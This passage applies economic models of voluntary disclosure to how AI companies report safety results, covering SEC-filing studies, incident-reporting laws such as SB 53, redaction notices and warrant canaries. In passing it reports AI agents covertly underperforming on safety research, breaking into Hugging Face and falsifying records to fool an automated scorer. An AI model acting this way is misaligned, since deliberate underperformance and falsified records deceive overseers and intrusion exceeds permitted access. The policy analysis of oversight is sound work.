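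Disclosure costs alone can stop the unravelling. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and disclosing it costs the company the equivalent of 0.1. In the costly-disclosure model that Smith sets out, the company then withholds anything below 0.2, so companies that stay silent have an average quality of 0.1. If the cost is 0.3, the company withholds anything below 0.6, and the average rises to 0.3. A company's silence is therefore less worrying when it has better reasons for secrecy.

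Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst she has seen. Few people read a system card of several hundred pages, so a company that chooses which results go in the summary is in much the same position as the salesman.

### When the silent party may know nothing

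Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing future earnings. The explanation that became standard is that a manager may have no information and no way to prove that he has none. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or hiding something, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

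Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let *u* be the chance that the company is uninformed. An informed company discloses its quality if it is above some threshold *T*. A company exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so *T* equals the average quality that silence implies:

T = [u × ½ + (1 − u) × T²/2] ÷ [u + (1 − u) × T]

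The solution is:

T = √u ÷ (1 + √u)

If listeners think there is a 90% chance that the company is informed, *u* is 0.1 and silence implies an average quality of about 0.24. Among 1,000 such companies, the 100 uninformed ones are all silent, and their average quality is 0.5. Of the 900 informed ones, about 216 have a quality below 0.24 and stay silent, and these average 0.12. The 316 silent companies together therefore average 0.24.

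If "dangerous" means a quality below 0.2, every company starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous. The last column below gives that chance after the company stays silent.

| Chance that the company is informed | Average quality that silence implies | Share of companies that are silent | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 92% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 63% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 28% |
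| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 21% |

Silence has a likelihood ratio above 1 in every row for the company in the model, but usually below 1 for a cautious evaluator. The company is keen to announce good news and the evaluator bad news, so silence from either suggests that it had none of the kind it likes to publish. A reader who treats a developer's silence like METR's will therefore adjust her estimate in the wrong direction.

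The table also shows how much a company with bad results gains if outsiders are unsure whether it ran the test. A company that mentions even once that it tested for a danger, without ever giving the result, loses most of that advantage.

Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more than voluntary disclosure models can explain. They may want a reputation for frankness, or fear that shareholders will sue them for keeping quiet. OpenAI's admission in November that GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research is hard to explain if the company cared only about its immediate reputation.

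### Whether people assume the worst

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

A receiver who treated silence as neutral would guess 3, the average of the five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then stay silent. Their numbers would average 1.5, half the receiver's guess. If receivers lowered their guess to 1.5, senders with a 2 would do better to show their number, and only the 1s would remain hidden.

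The unravelling was incomplete. Senders showed their favourable numbers and hid the unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers hid more.

Young and colleagues' participants, by contrast, readily held a politician's silence against him, but he had ignored a direct question, which makes the silence hard to miss. Readers of a company's safety documents are closer to Jin and colleagues' receivers, and are probably worse off, because experimenters can show people the hidden number round after round, while outsiders seldom learn what an AI company left out, and then only months later.

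### What companies had disclosed before 1,901 AI incidents

US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of AI harm that later occurred. The study collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. AI models sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and their labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the company had made filings both before and after the incident.

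In 852 of these cases (44.8%), the company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. In the other 1,049 (55.2%) it had not, and in 950 of those the next filing didn't mention the risk either. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The matching was lenient, since even a general sentence about the company's AI could count as a warning.

Companies had given no warning before 55% of these incidents, so the likelihood ratio of a filing's silence is at least 0.55, and silence can't lower a 20% prior below about 12%. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only about 1% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For these societal harms, the ratio is at least 0.99, so silence is practically worthless as evidence.

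Grossman's fourth condition may explain the gap. A company discloses bad news because its audience will otherwise assume worse and pay less, but investors have little reason to ask about a harm that costs the company nothing. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, which was serious for press freedom in Turkey but trivial for Alphabet's shareholders. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had disclosed the risk before 66% of its system failures but before none of its harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't rule out that some of these harms were expensive and that the companies hid it.

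Disclosure is improving. The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the study covers only companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. If Anthropic goes ahead with its flotation, it will have to start making these filings, and outsiders will be able to check which types of risk it leaves out. The databases also depend on press coverage, so the percentages leave out any incident that no journalist heard about.

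### Duties to report incidents

Lawmakers can make silence more informative by requiring companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 protects some employees who blow the whistle and requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each report must describe the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

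| Rule | Deadline for reporting | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the urgent cases | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state government | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
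| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office | Voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duty to report serious incidents is in force |

These duties strengthen the fourth premise, because a company that prefers to stay quiet now risks a fine. They do much less to support the fifth, that the public would have heard. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. McGuireWoods notes that from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year. Readers won't be able to tell which companies had the incidents in a summary, but if it lists none, they can be slightly more confident about every company the act covers.

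The main objection is that the thresholds are too high or too vague. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either from a loss of control or from someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceptively subverts its developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it could qualify only under the fourth. The agents falsified some records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and a company's lawyers could argue that this was not an attempt to subvert its controls. Models could therefore misbehave a great deal in a year with no reportable incident in California.

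If lawmakers lower the threshold, critics may make the opposite complaint, that trivial reports will bury the serious ones. AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, and few officials could read that many descriptions. But the FDA handles far more drug reports by using software to sort them first. A regulator could also require a full account of serious incidents and only a count of minor ones. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise governments to choose thresholds that suit the purpose of each rule, and to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

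I find no such easy answer to another problem, which is that the duty begins only when the company discovers something.

A company that catches 90% of its serious incidents and one that catches 30% both obey the law if they report all they catch. The first company's silence is much better evidence of safety, but the second has less paperwork and a cleaner record. Like Dye's uninformed manager, the second company has nothing to disclose about the incidents it misses. Lawmakers would have to add a duty to look for incidents, such as a minimum standard for monitoring agents, to make the second premise hold. SB 53 is a small step towards such a duty. According to the National Law Review, it requires a developer's published safety framework to explain how the developer governs internal use of its models.

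An effective duty to report would also change how people should read a lack of good news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that risk a lawsuit if they withhold bad news, and finds that this risk leads them to announce less good news. If firms must announce anything bad, their silence already suggests that things are fine. A company under a strict duty might therefore publish fewer reassurances, and readers would be wrong to take that as a bad sign.

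### Reports due on fixed dates

A fixed reporting date strengthens the fifth premise. If a company must publish its incidents every quarter, outsiders notice when a report is late and know when to start treating the company's silence as evidence. The company also can't wait for a convenient moment to publish.

But companies can meet a deadline without saying anything useful. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 annual filings. In those filings, the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

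Such warnings also change little after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 845 incidents where the company had disclosed the type of risk both before and after. In 88% of them, the company left the passage unchanged or made revisions that added nothing about the risk. They also cite research finding that cybersecurity warnings became worse predictors of later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led companies to warn regardless of their exposure. If every company warns about everything, investors can't use the warnings to tell which companies face more risk.

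Regulators can make generic answers harder to give by asking specific questions. They might ask how many agent runs a company's monitors examined that quarter, how many they flagged, and which dangers the company did not test for. A blank or a "not tested" would then show whether the first premise held. Because regulators choose which facts to ask for, companies also couldn't show only their best ones, as Milgrom's salesman does. Companies would learn to do well on the questions they expect, so regulators would need to change some questions periodically.

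### Notices that something is missing

A redaction notice doesn't free anyone to speak, but it shows readers where the fourth premise has failed, so they can stop treating the silence there as reassuring. It also shows that the company has information, which Dye's silent manager could leave in doubt.

*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, considers investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to know, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds. In the uniform example, suppose a notice raises readers' confidence that a company has a result from 50% to 90%. Silence then implies an average quality of 0.24 instead of 0.41, so companies with results between those figures would do better to publish them.

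Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its published safety documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Honest companies redact too. Smith cites research showing that listed firms often remove details from contracts they have to file. If 95% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones came with a redacted report, a redaction notice would raise a 20% prior probability that a model is dangerous only to 21%. Notices are more useful when the company states which conclusions the missing material affects, and when someone independent has read that material and judged the reasons for removing it, as METR did for one of Anthropic's reports.

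### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a regularly published statement that something has not happened, and the publisher drops the statement once that thing happens. Internet companies adopted canaries because the US government can order them to hand over data and forbid them to reveal the order. Apple said in its first transparency report, in 2013, that it had never received an order under section 215 of the Patriot Act, and it left the sentence out of later reports. Reddit dropped a similar statement from the report it published in 2016, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment.

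A canary makes the fourth premise hold by letting someone who can't speak warn others by stopping a regular statement. An AI evaluator could state every month that no company had prevented it from publishing a finding that would change its conclusions. Suppose readers think there is a 5% chance that a company has done so, and that the evaluator would then drop the statement 80% of the time. If the evaluator would drop it only 2% of the time when no company had done so, its disappearance raises the probability from 5% to 68%. If careless staff or nervous lawyers increase that 2% to 10%, the probability rises only to 30%.

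American courts have not settled whether dropping a canary statement amounts to revealing the secret order, or whether a court can order the publisher to keep making the statement when it is no longer true. In 2015 Australia made it an offence to reveal whether or not a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data exists, which rules out a canary for those warrants.

These doubts mostly concern government orders. An evaluator's obligations come mainly from its contract with a developer, and the two can agree in writing that the evaluator may publish a canary and later remove it. If a developer refused, the evaluator could say publicly that it asks every company for this term and that not all accept. Naming companies would be harder. METR's confidentiality policy already warns staff against remarks that let listeners work out a secret by elimination, and a separate canary for each developer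 would let readers do this. A single canary for all developers would protect the secret better, but readers would not know which company to worry about.

Somebody also has to notice when the statement disappears. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its partners ran a website that tracked internet companies' canaries but closed it in 2016, partly because the statements had no standard form and changes were hard to interpret. Fixed dates and unchanging wording would help.

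A canary can't reveal what its publisher doesn't know. Before OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it could honestly have published a canary saying that it knew of no such attack.
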